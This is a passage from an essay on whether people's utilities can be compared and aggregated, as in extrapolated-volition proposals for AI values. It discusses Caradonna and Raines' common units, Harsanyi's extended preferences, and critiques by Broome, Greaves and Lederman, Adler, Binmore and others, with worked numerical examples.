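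Nobody can run the extrapolation to see who is right. The picture of diverging walkers depends on reflection being at least partly a random walk, whereas Yudkowsky expected shared facts and arguments to steer people in similar directions. The essay is also about whether people would agree on a nearly ideal future, which requires much more agreement than emergency first aid does. Both sides could be right, because extrapolated people might agree on preventing obvious disasters but disagree about what to do with the galaxies. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. It targets a messy collection of people and organisations with different goals.

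### A yardstick outside everyone's preferences

Even if complete agreement is unlikely, partial agreement might still yield a common unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) specify exactly what this would take. They start with each person's ranking of possible states of society, which provides less information than gambles do. At this stage, any numbers that preserve a person's ranking can serve as that person's utility function. They then look for something outside all these rankings that can serve as a common standard for everyone, as the bath does for the two thermometers.

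The simplest common unit is an amount of an ordinary good. Suppose each person's utility equals the number of grams of gold available plus an amount that depends on everything else. One more gram then raises everyone's utility by 1, however much gold there already is, so a gram of gold can serve as the unit. Economists call such a good a numeraire.

Caradonna and Raines generalise this to what they call a virtual commodity, a family of changes to the state of society with one change for each amount t. Write φₜ(x) for the state that results from adding t units of the commodity to state x. The family has to obey two rules:

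φ₀(x) = x

φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x)

Adding zero units of gold to an economy leaves it unchanged, and adding t units and then s units is the same as adding s + t units at once. Multiplying every quantity in the economy by eᵗ follows the same two rules, because e⁰ = 1 and multiplying by eᵗ and then by eˢ is the same as multiplying by eˢ⁺ᵗ. One can define both changes without knowing anything about anyone's preferences, which makes them an objective yardstick.

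A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible amount t. If Ana's utility is the logarithm of the food she gets, then multiplying all quantities by eᵗ adds exactly t to it, so proportional growth is a unit for her. An extra kilogram of food is not a unit for this utility function, since it adds less the more she already has. For a commodity to work as a unit for some version of a person's utility, more of it must always be better for them, and adding the same amount to two states must never reverse their preference between the two. Caradonna and Raines call several people's utilities interpersonally comparable when a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

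Every utility function has infinitely many units of this kind, but two utility functions for the same preferences can share a unit only if they differ by a constant. For example, if adding t units of a commodity raises u by t, it raises 2u by 2t, so the commodity cannot be a unit for both.

The paper shows that once utilities are comparable in this sense, a planner must rank states by the unweighted sum of people's utilities if the ranking meets four conditions. The ranking must use only comparisons of gains and obey the pair-by-pair condition from Sen's theorem. It must also place one state above another when it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and it must not depend on which person has which utility function.

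A small example shows how these conditions lead to a sum. Suppose Ana and Ben have utilities of (3, 1) in one state and (2, 2) in another. Subtracting 2 from all of Ana's numbers and 1 from all of Ben's leaves every gain the same, so it cannot affect the ranking. The pairs become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ only in who gets the 1, so the planner must be indifferent between them. The same argument applies to any two states with equal totals. A state with (4, 1) ranks above (3, 1), because Ana gains and Ben loses nothing, so it also ranks above (2, 2). In the same way, any state with a larger total ranks above one with a smaller total.

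The proof closely follows one that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published in 1977. Earlier theorists had assumed that gains were comparable, and Caradonna and Raines use the common unit to justify that assumption. The last condition gives everyone equal weight. It is a principle of fairness, and someone who wanted Ben to count double would reject it.

### Testing for a common unit

The paper also gives a way to find out whether a set of utility functions has a common unit. A person's gradient at a given state is an arrow that points in the direction of change that raises their utility fastest, and a longer arrow means a faster rise. The affine hull of several gradients contains every arrow one can make by multiplying them by numbers that add up to 1, some of which may be negative, and adding the results. For two different gradients it is the whole straight line through their tips.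 The utilities are comparable exactly when, at every state, zero lies outside this hull. (The theorem assumes that the number of independent gradients stays the same from state to state.)

A common unit requires, at each state, a direction of change v that raises everyone's utility at a rate of exactly 1. No such v exists if people's utility gradients, weighted by numbers that add up to 1, sum to zero. With the same weights, people's rates of gain along v would have to sum to both 1, because each rate is 1, and 0, because the weighted gradients sum to zero.

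In two dimensions, the first number is the amount of apple Ana gets and the second is the amount Ben gets.

- Ana's gradient is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), so each cares only about their own share. The line through the tips consists of all points whose coordinates add up to 1, and it misses zero. The direction v = (1, 1), a little more apple for both, raises each person's utility at a rate of 1. They pass.
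- Ana's gradient is (1, 0) and Ben's is (−1, 0), so Ben wants Ana to have less. Half of one plus half of the other is zero. They fail, and indeed no change would please both.
- Ana's gradient is (1, 0) and Ben's is (2, 0), so both want Ana to have more and Ben's utility rises twice as fast. Twice the first minus the second is zero, and 2 and −1 add up to 1. They fail too.

Directly opposed interests are a problem whatever numbers one uses. If no change from some state would make everybody better off, then no virtual commodity can be good for everyone in that state, and no common unit exists. Ana and Ben are always in such a state when they divide an apple with nothing left over, since each extra bite for Ana is one less for Ben. This account therefore gives them no comparison when they most need one, unless it also considers states in which some of the apple is wasted.

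Ben's gradient of (2, 0) raises a different problem. He and Ana have identical preferences, and the account excludes the possibility that he cares twice as much as she does. By the same rule, the two travellers with identical preferences about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam must have equal amounts at stake. Caradonna and Raines aim to say when a planner can consistently treat utilities as having a common unit, and they make "no claim that comparable profiles reflect the literal felicities experienced by each individual". A planner who doubled one traveller's numbers might be right about how that traveller feels, but would need evidence beyond the two travellers' preferences.

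The test can show that a sum of welfare losses lacks a common unit even when it looks reasonable. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income that would leave it equally well off at some fixed reference prices. Caradonna and Raines apply this measure to three households and two price reforms that raise the same revenue. The losses add up to about 1.55 under reform A and 1.31 under reform B, so B seems better. But multiplying the three gradients by 6, −9 and 4, which add up to 1, and summing the results gives zero, so the losses have no common unit. If the unit is instead a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the losses add up to about 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, and A is better.

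But passing the test doesn't determine anyone's multiplier. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) also pass, with v = (1, ½), although Ben's utility has doubled since the first example. More generally, if no person's gradient is a combination of the others', any rescaling of their utilities will pass. With the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), every way of dividing the whole apple gives the same sum of utilities, but with (1, 0) and (0, 2), the sum is highest when Ben gets the whole apple. Choosing v means choosing how much apple for Ben counts as equal to one bite for Ana. Their preferences about X, Y, Z and W are independent in the same sense, so the test rules out neither X nor Y.

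A large population narrows the choice of common unit. Suppose Eva cares equally about Ana's share and Ben's, so that her gradient points in the direction (1, 1). If the planner has chosen v = (1, 1), her gradient has to be (½, ½), because a gradient of (1, 1) would make her utility rise along v at a rate of 2 instead of 1. The same rule sets a multiplier for anyone else whose utility rises along v. The planner therefore has to choose only one direction of change, rather than a separate ratio for each of several billion people. If preferences are sufficiently varied, a limited number of parameters describes all possible common units. In many cases, though, no common unit exists, because each additional person adds requirements that a single commodity has to meet.

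### Three familiar rules, three units

If extrapolation made everyone's preferences over gambles fit a utility function, common units would be easier to find. Caradonna and Raines consider people who choose between lotteries over several money prizes and always prefer more money. Here the state x is a lottery, a list of the probability of each prize, and adding a virtual commodity means moving probability from some prizes to others.

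One way to get a common unit for people's utilities is to choose a fixed shift in probabilities. Any shift will do, provided that everyone would welcome it. The planner divides each person's utilities by how much that person gains from the shift, then adds the results. This gives a weighted sum of ordinary gamble-based utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights, and Caradonna and Raines attribute this to the many shifts that could serve as the unit, each of which gives its own set of weights.

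If the shift goes from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range. Adding them up is then relative utilitarianism, a form of range normalisation.

The third rule comes from a shift whose size depends on the starting lottery. Adding t units multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by eᵗ and takes the extra probability from the worst prize. This multiplies each person's expected gain over the worst prize by eᵗ, so it adds exactly t to the logarithm of that gain. These logarithms are now the comparable utilities, and the lottery that maximises their sum also maximises the product of the gains. Choosing that lottery is the Nash rule, which has the same form as a well-known solution to bargaining problems.

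Cleo and Dan can use any of these units when they decide between 50 million for certain and the coin toss.

| What adding the unit does | Cleo's multiplier | Dan's multiplier | 50 million for certain | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from nothing to 100 million | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Moves probability from nothing to 50 million | 1.11 | 5 | 2.00 | 3.06 |
| Moves probability from 50 to 100 million | 10 | 1.25 | 9.25 | 5.63 |
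| Scales up the chance of any grant (product of gains) | – | – | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. The town should take the certain 50 million according to the first and third rows, and toss the coin according to the second and fourth. All four units pass both the gradient test and the doubling test. If Dan's original numbers double, so does his gain from each fixed shift, and dividing by that gain removes the change. In the last row, doubling his numbers doubles both products, so their order stays the same. The choice of shift has replaced the arbitrary choice of multiplier.

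For a sufficiently varied group of people with preferences of this kind, the only common units are fixed shifts, the scaling used in the Nash rule, and mixtures of the two. Caradonna and Raines see this as an answer to critics who call the use of gamble-based utilities arbitrary, since these utilities and their logarithms are nearly the only versions that can share a unit. But they accept that when several units are available, the choice between them depends on "additional economic or normative considerations". The comparison is therefore not yet computable, because two people could know everything about Cleo and Dan, follow the theory correctly, and still give the town different advice.

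People could have a common unit of utility if they all shared a single preference. Arbital suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips. If everyone preferred some other future to that one, moving probability from the paperclips to the other future would be a valid unit for all of humanity, however much people disagreed about everything else. The unit would treat this shift as worth the same to each person. Suppose the shift covers half the distance between Gil's worst and best outcomes but only a thousandth of that distance for Hana, who cares far more about other things. If both start with scales from 0 to 1, Hana's multiplier would be 500 times Gil's, and she would win almost every other dispute between them. If even one person didn't mind the paperclips, the unit would be unusable, and the planner would have to find a different shift or leave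 that person out.

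## Ranking other people's lives: extended preferences

A common wish to avoid the paperclips would give Gil and Hana a shared unit without either of them comparing their lives. A more direct approach is to ask people to make the comparison. Would you rather be Ana in outcome X, with Ana's body, history and tastes, or Ben in outcome Y, with his? Kenneth Arrow called such judgements extended sympathy. A preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another is an extended preference, and Harsanyi hoped to base interpersonal comparisons on these preferences. If he was right, idealised preferences could supply a common unit without a planner having to choose one.

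Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, imagine two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Their ordinary preferences cover only their own suppers. But Makena can also rank four lives: being herself and eating meat, being herself and eating fish, being Laurence and eating meat, and being Laurence and eating fish. In the last two she would have Laurence's tastes, so her own preference for meat is no reason to rank his fish supper lower. Her ranking of all four shows whether she thinks she is better off with meat than Laurence is with fish, which no ranking of one person's suppers could show.

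### How one judge's answers fix the units

Suppose a judge, Iris, considers the eight lives that Ana and Ben could have under X, Y, Z and W. She thinks being Ben in Y would be best and being Ben in Z worst, so she assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. Gambles can then place other lives on this scale, as they did for the traveller's utility for Bangkok. Iris is indifferent between being Ana in X and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of being Ben in Y and a 10 per cent chance of being Ben in Z, so being Ana in X has a utility of 0.9. She is indifferent between being Ana in Y and a similar lottery with a 40 per cent chance of being Ben in Y, so being Ana in Y has a utility of 0.4. Suppose Iris also shares Ana's preferences about Ana's life and Ben's preferences about his. The other numbers then follow from Ana's and Ben's original utilities.

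| Outcome | Being Ana | Being Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Writing v for Iris's utilities and u for Ana's and Ben's own,

v(Ana) = 0.5·u(Ana) + 0.4

v(Ben) = 1·u(Ben) + 0

One step on Ben's scale is therefore worth two steps on Ana's, and Y wins, as it did when we doubled Ben's numbers. Iris has also compared levels, since she considers Ana in Y exactly as well off as Ben in W. Her answers pass the doubling test. If Ben's own numbers had been twice as large, Iris would still have given the same answers about his life, and his multiplier would have been 0.5 instead of 1. Rescaling Iris's numbers changes both columns in the same proportion. A single judge therefore supplies the missing ratio between Ana's unit and Ben's.

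Another judge, Jon, may answer differently. He thinks being Ana in X would be best and being Ben in Z worst. On a scale from 0 to 1 between these lives, he puts Ana in Y at 0.2 and Ben in Y at 0.6. Ana's step is worth 0.8 and Ben's 0.6, so X wins by 1.06 to 0.80. Extended preferences give a definite answer for everybody only if all judges would answer alike or there is some way to combine their answers.

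One might doubt that Iris and Jon are expressing real preferences. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, asks how Sue Dean, born in 1980, could compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's by imagining herself in each. Arguably, nobody born in 1980 could have lived either life, so Sue would be comparing two impossible situations. Greaves and Lederman reply with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who notices that somebody in a supermarket is spilling sugar before he realises that he is the one doing it. Believing "I am making a mess" differs from believing that a certain shopper is making a mess, and preferences can be first-personal in the same way. People can also prefer things they think impossible, as when someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be healthy. Whatever explains Perry's belief should also explain Sue's preference, so it makes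 sense to ask which life she would prefer, even if the question is very hard to answer.

### Harsanyi's case for agreement

Harsanyi thought that judges like Iris and Jon would agree if they described the lives fully enough. Suppose Iris would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and Jon a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something caused this difference, perhaps genes or upbringing. The same psychological laws apply to both of them, so Jon would have had Iris's preferences if he had been exposed to everything that shaped her. Harsanyi proposed adding these causes to the description of each life. The judges would then compare two packages, each made up of a life, the taste for it and the upbringing that produces the taste. He expected them to rank these packages alike, because whatever had made them differ was now part of what they were judging. Arrow similarly reasoned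 that if the list of goods includes both wine and the ability to enjoy it, everyone should have the same utility function for the complete list.

CEV seems to offer what this argument requires. If people "knew more", they would know how Ana and Ben came to have their tastes and what these tastes do for them. Thinking faster would let them work through all the packages. If they had "grown up farther together", they would also have shared more influences. Harsanyi's argument would then apply to extrapolated people even if it fails for us, who know very little about each other's lives.

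Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, found a mistake in the argument that no amount of knowledge would repair. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on their age, t:

u(c, e; t) = (t/100)·log c + (1 − t/100)·log e

Comfort matters more as the person gets older. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, their utility is about 3.81 at the age of thirty and 3.93 at sixty. It would be wrong to conclude that they want to be older. Dividing the formula by t/100 gives

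v(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1)·log e

which represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age. Yet the utility of the same life now falls from about 12.70 at thirty to 6.55 at sixty. Both formulas contain age as a cause of the person's preferences, and neither contains any information about whether they would like to be older. Each age comes with its own scale, and nothing in the formulas connects one age's scale with another's. The missing common unit has reappeared inside one person.

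Harsanyi's argument treats upbringing the way this mistaken reader treats age. One formula may well give anybody's extended preferences from the causes that shaped them, but it contains a separate ranking of lives for each set of causes, and no further ranking on which all these people agree. Jon can consider what it would be like to have had Iris's upbringing, but his own still shapes how he ranks the two packages. Broome gives himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he thinks an academic has some slight chance of adding to knowledge. He recognises that he would not care about this as a financial adviser, but he cares about it now, and he would expect an adviser to have the opposite preference.

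CEV could try to produce the agreement by giving everyone the same causes, which Harsanyi's argument could not do. If people with the same causes have the same extended preferences, they would then agree. Growing up farther together would make their causes more alike, although people would start with different genes and childhoods. But this would not show which upbringing to give them. If everyone grew up under Iris's influences, a step for Ben would be worth two for Ana, and Y would win. Under Jon's influences, a step for Ben would be worth three quarters of a step for Ana, and X would win. Broome's formula covers both cases and favours neither. Somebody would have to choose the influences, or find a reason to prefer whatever mixture the actual population happens to produce.

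Broome also considers a separate argument that he finds in Harsanyi and Arrow. If I had every one of Ben's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so being Ben in Y would be exactly as good for me as Y is for Ben. The same is true for Jon, Iris and everyone else. If people always preferred what would be better for them, they would therefore all rank the lives in the same way. Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people always prefer what would be better for them. A third person's preference for being Ben can hardly be what makes Ben better off than Ana. Ben's being better off would have to be a fact that a well-informed person could recognise, and Broome doubts that there is always such a fact. Life contains different sorts of goods, such as knowledge and luxury, and two people can weigh them differently without either being irrational, ignorant or mistaken.

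If there are such facts about who is better off, knowing more would help people find them, but the comparisons would then rest on those facts, and the extended preferences would only reflect them. Broome drew a similar lesson in *Extended preferences* (1998). He argued that preferences cannot support interpersonal comparisons. Since he was sure that such comparisons are possible, he rejected the view that all our information about people's well-being has to come from preferences.

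### Knowing another life from the inside

Iris may not know what Ben's life is like, however many facts she has about him. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, which Villiger (2024) credits with starting a wide discussion, is about experiences that both teach a person something they could not have learned otherwise and change their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the topic gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Only someone who has done it truly knows what it is like, and it can also alter their core preferences and life goals.

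R. A. Briggs connected these cases to comparisons between people in *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2015). If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and an experience changes someone's preferences, then asking whether that person is better off afterwards is much like asking whether one person is better off than another. Someone who wanted travel before having a child and wants evenings at home afterwards has had two sets of preferences. Each set has its own unit, and the units are not made comparable by the same person having held both.

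This makes it hard to create a well-informed judge. Suppose the dynamic gives Iris the experience of living as Ana and then as Ben, so that she knows what she is comparing. If the experience changes what she cares about, the resulting judge has values that Iris never had, and these may depend on whose life she lived last. If the dynamic restores her old values but lets her keep the memories, she may no longer feel the appeal of what Ben loved. If it removes the memories as well, she knows no more about the two lives than she did at the start.

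The difficulty is probably a matter of degree. Someone who has devoted years to the piano knows something about a cellist's life, and a superintelligent AI could presumably find much better ways to convey the rest. Iris may not need to be exact, either. To choose between X and Y, she only has to know whether Ben's step is worth more than about 1.11 of Ana's. She might be confident that it is while being very unsure whether the true figure is 2 or 5. But the dilemma returns in close cases, and where two lives differ mostly in what the people living them think worth having. A judge who fully adopts both Ana's and Ben's values then has two rankings and still needs a way to combine them.

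### When judges disagree with people about their own lives

When we calculated Iris's table, we assumed that she accepted Ana's preferences about Ana's life. Harsanyi called this requirement the principle of acceptance and saw it as a safeguard against people deciding what is good for others. It also means that two answers from Iris are enough to determine all the numbers. Greaves and Lederman argue that well-informed, rational people need not satisfy the principle.

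They take up Broome's example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga might think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather they were frustrated. She would prefer being Neil stuck in a university to being Neil thriving at a bank, although Neil himself would prefer the bank. More information about Neil might not change her preference, because she already knows what he wants.

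The disagreement can lead to a contradiction. Suppose everyone agrees that Olga has more talent for banking and Neil more talent for research, and that it is better to be good at one's job. If either of them must be a banker, both would rather be Olga, and if either must be an academic, both would rather be Neil. This is enough to fill in an abstract argument that Greaves and Lederman give. Respecting each person's preferences about their own life, as well as every preference that Olga and Neil share, implies that

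- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because that is what she wants;
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both would rather be her;
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because that is what he wants;
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both would rather be him.

This puts Olga the academic above herself. Yet each judge's ranking is consistent. Olga puts both academic lives above both banking lives, and Neil does the reverse. The cycle appears only when we combine their rankings of each other's lives with the rule that each person has the final say over their own.

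Greaves and Lederman consider three ways out for preference-based theories of well-being and reject them all. One is to give up the principle of acceptance, but the theory might then count something as better for Neil that he does not want even after full reflection. Another is to require ideal judges to follow the facts about who is better off where there are any, and let them differ elsewhere. Any remaining disagreement between two ideal judges would then imply that there is no fact about who is better off. In a whole country, someone would almost always disagree, so almost no two people's lives would be comparable.

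The third option is to count judges as fully rational only if their rankings match the facts about well-being. Fully rational judges would then agree by definition. What Robert would want under ideal conditions could depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her, because being ideally rational would include agreeing with her ideal self. Greaves and Lederman expect most people who base well-being on preferences to dislike this. Supporters of CEV might mind less, since CEV already extrapolates people together, and what each comes to want may depend on whom they grew up with.

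But this position is also circular, which is a harder problem for CEV. Greaves and Lederman compare it to a theory on which 1 + 1 equals 2 because rational people believe it, where being rational includes having true beliefs about arithmetic. If Iris and Jon were told to adopt whatever ranking ideally rational people share, they could both settle on hers, on his, or on anything in between, so a procedure with that instruction would have no single output. Among the situations in which everybody agrees, we could pick the one most similar to the actual world, but the ranking people shared there would depend on how we measured similarity. Moving Jon all the way to Iris's ranking might be a small change on one measure and a large one on another.

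### Judges who care and still differ

Adler responds to these difficulties by changing the judges' task and no longer expecting them to agree. He thinks the question "Who would you rather be?" may bring in reasons unrelated to how well a life goes. For example, one wrongdoer spends many years in prison and another escapes punishment. A judge who believes wrongdoing deserves punishment might rather be the prisoner on moral grounds, but this would not make the prisoner better off.

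Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, which he defines as care and concern for somebody. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. She does not have to imagine being born in Egypt. This does not work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because Sue cannot care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. For these comparisons, Adler asks her to judge directly which of the two is better off.

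This gives the judge a sensible question, but it connects preferences to a common unit much less directly. Adler denies that the account is viciously circular. The account explains well-being in terms of people's thoughts about well-being, as one might explain redness in terms of what looks red to normal observers. The comparison with colour works best where suitably placed observers agree. If half of them saw a tomato as red and half as green under the same light, we could not use their reports to settle its colour.

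Adler allows his idealised judges to differ, and suggests combining their rankings with a Pooling Rule: one life is at least as good as another if every judge ranks it at least as high. For Iris and Jon, this means that Ana in X is better off than Ben in X, but that Ana in X and Ben in Y are incomparable, because Iris prefers Ben's life and Jon prefers Ana's. If we pool their views about gains in the same way, we also can't tell whether Ben's gain from moving to Y is larger than Ana's loss, so we could not use a plain sum to choose between X and Y. Adler thinks this may be the right result. If facts about well-being are just what idealised judges agree on, there may be no fact where they disagree. The rule would suit a version of CEV that left alone any matter on which people's comparisons did not cohere. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) also uses an incomplete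 ranking, but of combined psychological and physical states.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, consider so much incomparability a fatal defect. If a single idealised judge regards education as a bane, the Pooling Rule no longer implies that an educated life is better than an otherwise similar life with less education. A single judge could block comparisons based on health or pleasure in the same way. They also prove that the problem extends beyond Adler's rule. Their theorem covers any rule for ranking lives that respects unanimous preferences, treats people evenhandedly, ranks each pair of lives using only the judges' preferences about that pair, and ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C. If the judges could hold a sufficiently wide range of views, each judge can prevent such a rule from ranking a life above another that the judge prefers.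 This result is more damaging than Arrow's theorem, which applies only to complete rankings, because it also covers rules that leave some pairs unranked.

They recommend dropping the pair-by-pair condition. The Kemeny–Young rule, for example, does without it and chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest pairwise preferences, counted across all judges. If a third judge ranked the eight lives in the same order as Iris, the rule would choose that order over Jon's. Because the rule uses only the order of the lives, it needs no unit, but it also ignores how far apart the judges place them. An AI that knew only that Ben in Y is better off than Ana in X could not tell whether Ben has more to gain than Ana has to lose. Greaves and Lederman therefore suggest looking for a similar rule that works with utilities.

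### The weights come back

Adding the judges' utilities raises the original problem again, with the judges in place of Ana and Ben. On the scales we have used, Iris puts Y ahead of X by 0.40 and Jon puts X ahead of Y by 0.26, so Y wins by 0.14. But this result fails the doubling test, because if we double Jon's utilities, his lead for X becomes 0.52 and X wins by 0.12.

Greaves and Lederman mention in a note that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies here too, so a combined ranking that meets its conditions must follow a weighted sum of the judges' utilities, but somebody has to supply the weights. A further judge who ranked being Iris against being Jon could compare their units, but there would be more than one such judge, and they could disagree too. Another option is to rescale every judge's utilities to the same range. A related proposal scores each life by its position in a judge's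 ranking. Greaves and Lederman object that anyone happy with such a rule could have applied it to people's ordinary preferences, without asking who would rather be whom.

Moving the question up a level may still make it easier. Let a and b be the values that a judge gives to one step for Ana and one for Ben, and w the judge's weight. In the combined ranking, the value of Ben's step relative to Ana's is

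(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂) / (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)

and similarly for more judges. With positive weights, this always lies between the lowest and the highest of the judges' own ratios. Iris's ratio is 2 and Jon's is 0.75, on opposite sides of the 1.11 at which Y overtakes X, so the weights decide. If reflection raised Jon's ratio to 1.2, Y would win whatever weights we chose. Extrapolation would therefore not have to produce complete agreement to settle a particular conflict. It would have to bring every judge to the same side of the line, or leave so few on the other side that no reasonable choice of weights would let them decide. With billions of judges and many conflicts, it is hard to know how often this would happen, and "reasonable" would need some defence.

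### Whether the numbers measure strength

Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that recent models, including Adler's, still fail to compare how strongly different people prefer things. One of these models began with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought we already compare other people's mental states with our own whenever we interpret what they do. Ruth Weintraub replied that interpreting people might only force us to place everyone's utilities on the same interval, a convention that doesn't show how strong their preferences are. Mauro Rossi then defended a principle of similarity, by which we believe that people in the same circumstances would form the same preferences.

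Gandjour objects that people are usually in different circumstances, and that Rossi's principle then gives only ratios within each person's scale, which don't relate Ana's unit to Ben's. Broome's objection also applies to the principle if "the same circumstances" includes a person's whole formative history. The principle might then correctly predict what Jon would want after Iris's upbringing without comparing that with what he wants now.

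Gandjour argues that Adler's sympathetic judges face a dilemma. Adler lets them be paternalistic, so a judge who cares about somebody might still prefer that they have a healthier life than they want, because the judge thinks they undervalue health. If judges may override people's preferences like this, Gandjour says, Adler needs a theory of when it is justified, and he does not supply one. If they may not, Gandjour sees no advantage in sympathy over empathy. That second conclusion seems hasty, because sympathy would still spare Sue from imagining that she is Cleopatra. But the builder of a dynamic must still decide how far one person's extrapolated judgement can count against another's wishes for their own life. Adler also offers a version that forbids paternalism, and observes that judges could still disagree in their comparisons between people.

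Gandjour's last criticism is that utilities derived from gambles do not measure strength of preference, so neither Harsanyi's numbers nor Adler's can show whose preference is stronger. This is certainly true of comparisons between Ana's and Ben's separate utilities. Iris's answers do contain a ratio between their steps, because she has considered gambles that include both lives, but it is uncertain whether that ratio measures how much each has to gain. If Iris dislikes risk, she may rate being Ana in X at 0.9 mainly because she would hate to end up as Ben in Z. A bolder judge with the same view of how well each life goes might say 0.7. The ratio therefore combines Iris's opinion of the lives with her attitude to gambling on them.

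### A shared standard and a correct one

The game theorist Ken Binmore expects people to agree on comparisons for a different reason. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he calls extended preferences empathetic preferences and explains them as products of evolution. People who live together constantly need to divide food, work and other things, and a common sense of what counts as a fair exchange lets them do so faster and with fewer fights. They learn how to compare one person's gain with another's from those around them, much as they learn a language. Through social evolution, in which people copy whatever seems to work, these comparisons gradually change until nobody could do better by adopting different ones. Binmore calls this an empathy equilibrium, and argues that people with a shared culture could come to make the same comparisons there.

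This would answer Broome in one respect. Olga and Neil would have grown up with a way of trading an academic's life against a banker's, as people grow up with a currency, so they would not have to discover a hidden fact about which is better. CEV could in principle run this process for longer and over the whole of humanity, which could fairly be described as growing up farther together. If everyone ended with the same ratio between Ana's step and Ben's, there would be no need to weigh different judges against each other.

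Binmore's account of how the standard forms is also a reason to be wary of it, because the standard adapts to people's bargaining power. In his model, once people's comparisons have had time to adjust to a recurring problem, applying them gives the same division as bargaining with no thought of fairness. If Ben's ancestors could always walk away from a deal more easily than Ana's, the two families might come to agree sincerely on a standard that favours Ben. Their agreement would not be evidence that people like Ben feel more or have more at stake. Millikan and Nannikan could likewise agree on the mass of the electron because they grew up in a town where everybody believed the same wrong figure.

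Whether this matters depends on whether there is an independent fact about how much each person has to gain. If there is, a shared standard can be mistaken, and an AI would need evidence about Ana and Ben besides everyone's agreement. If there isn't, calling a standard "correct" can mean little more than that people would continue to accept it once they understood it. Some standards would fail that test. Extrapolated people who "knew more" would know where their comparisons came from, and Ana might stop accepting one that she could trace to her ancestors' weak bargaining position. She and Ben would then have to find another under whatever conditions the extrapolation gave them. If those conditions again let Ben walk away more easily, the new standard could favour him for the same reason the old one did.

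## Whether better knowledge would reveal how strongly people feel

If there is an independent fact about how much Ana and Ben each have to gain, it is probably a fact about their minds, because their choices don't show it. Suppose Kai and Lotte both prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and each would climb exactly four flights of stairs to get it. Kai feels everything intensely, and all of Lotte's feelings are a tenth as strong as his. Every benefit and every cost in her life is therefore a tenth as large, so she makes the same choices as he does. The same utility function describes them both, yet if there were only one scoop of vanilla left, many people would give it to Kai. Someone who is conscious but completely paralysed makes no visible choices, and nobody would conclude that nothing matters to them.

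On this view, people compare each other's gains badly because they can't see into each other's minds, and an AI with a complete readout of both brains could do much better. Economists have long disagreed about this. William Stanley Jevons, quoted in Narens and Luce (1983), wrote that he saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Ng (2004), in *Welfare Economics*, imagined that neurologists might, perhaps in a thousand years, build a "eudaimonometer" that measures happiness from some reaction in the brain. The sum of everyone's happiness would then be an objective quantity, although the feelings it adds up are subjective.

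### What a brain reading could establish

Arbital mentions a measurement of this kind when discussing the person with circular pizza preferences. One way to help them would be to work out how happy each slice would make them, "in terms of emotional intensity as measured in neurotransmitters", and offer the one they would enjoy most. The suggestion concerns only one person, but it might be extended to comparisons between people. If some chemical signal rises by 15 units when Ana gets her way and by 10 when Ben gets his, perhaps Ana gains more.

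Researchers can check such a signal against what one person says and does, but they have no similar check for comparing two people. Ben might have twice as many receptors for the chemical, so that 10 units affect him as much as 20 affect Ana. An AI could count the receptors, but it would then have to know how much receptors contribute to feeling. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, point out that anyone who claims to have found happiness in the brain or the bloodstream must first assume that people's reports of happiness are meaningful. If Ana's 7 out of 10 stands for more happiness than Ben's 7, a measure fitted to their reports will wrongly rate them as equally happy. Pivato, who calls the imaginary instrument a hedometer, adds that nobody could verify its accuracy even if they had one.

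Better knowledge might reveal how strongly people feel. Two people in exactly the same brain state presumably feel the same, so the difficulty in comparing feelings comes from differences between brains. A good theory of how brains produce feelings might show which differences matter, much as the theory of heat explains why thermometers filled with different liquids roughly agree. A superintelligent AI might find such a theory, if one exists.

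The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Progress Report* describes a project that tries to compare happiness across people using brain activity, on the grounds that behaviour alone cannot support the comparison. The researchers analysed a large database of brain scans and found that the marginal utility of money, the benefit from having a little more of it, is lower for people with higher incomes. Most economists would have guessed this, which is mildly encouraging. But to conclude that a poor person gains more than a rich one, we have to assume that equal signals in their brains mean equal gains.

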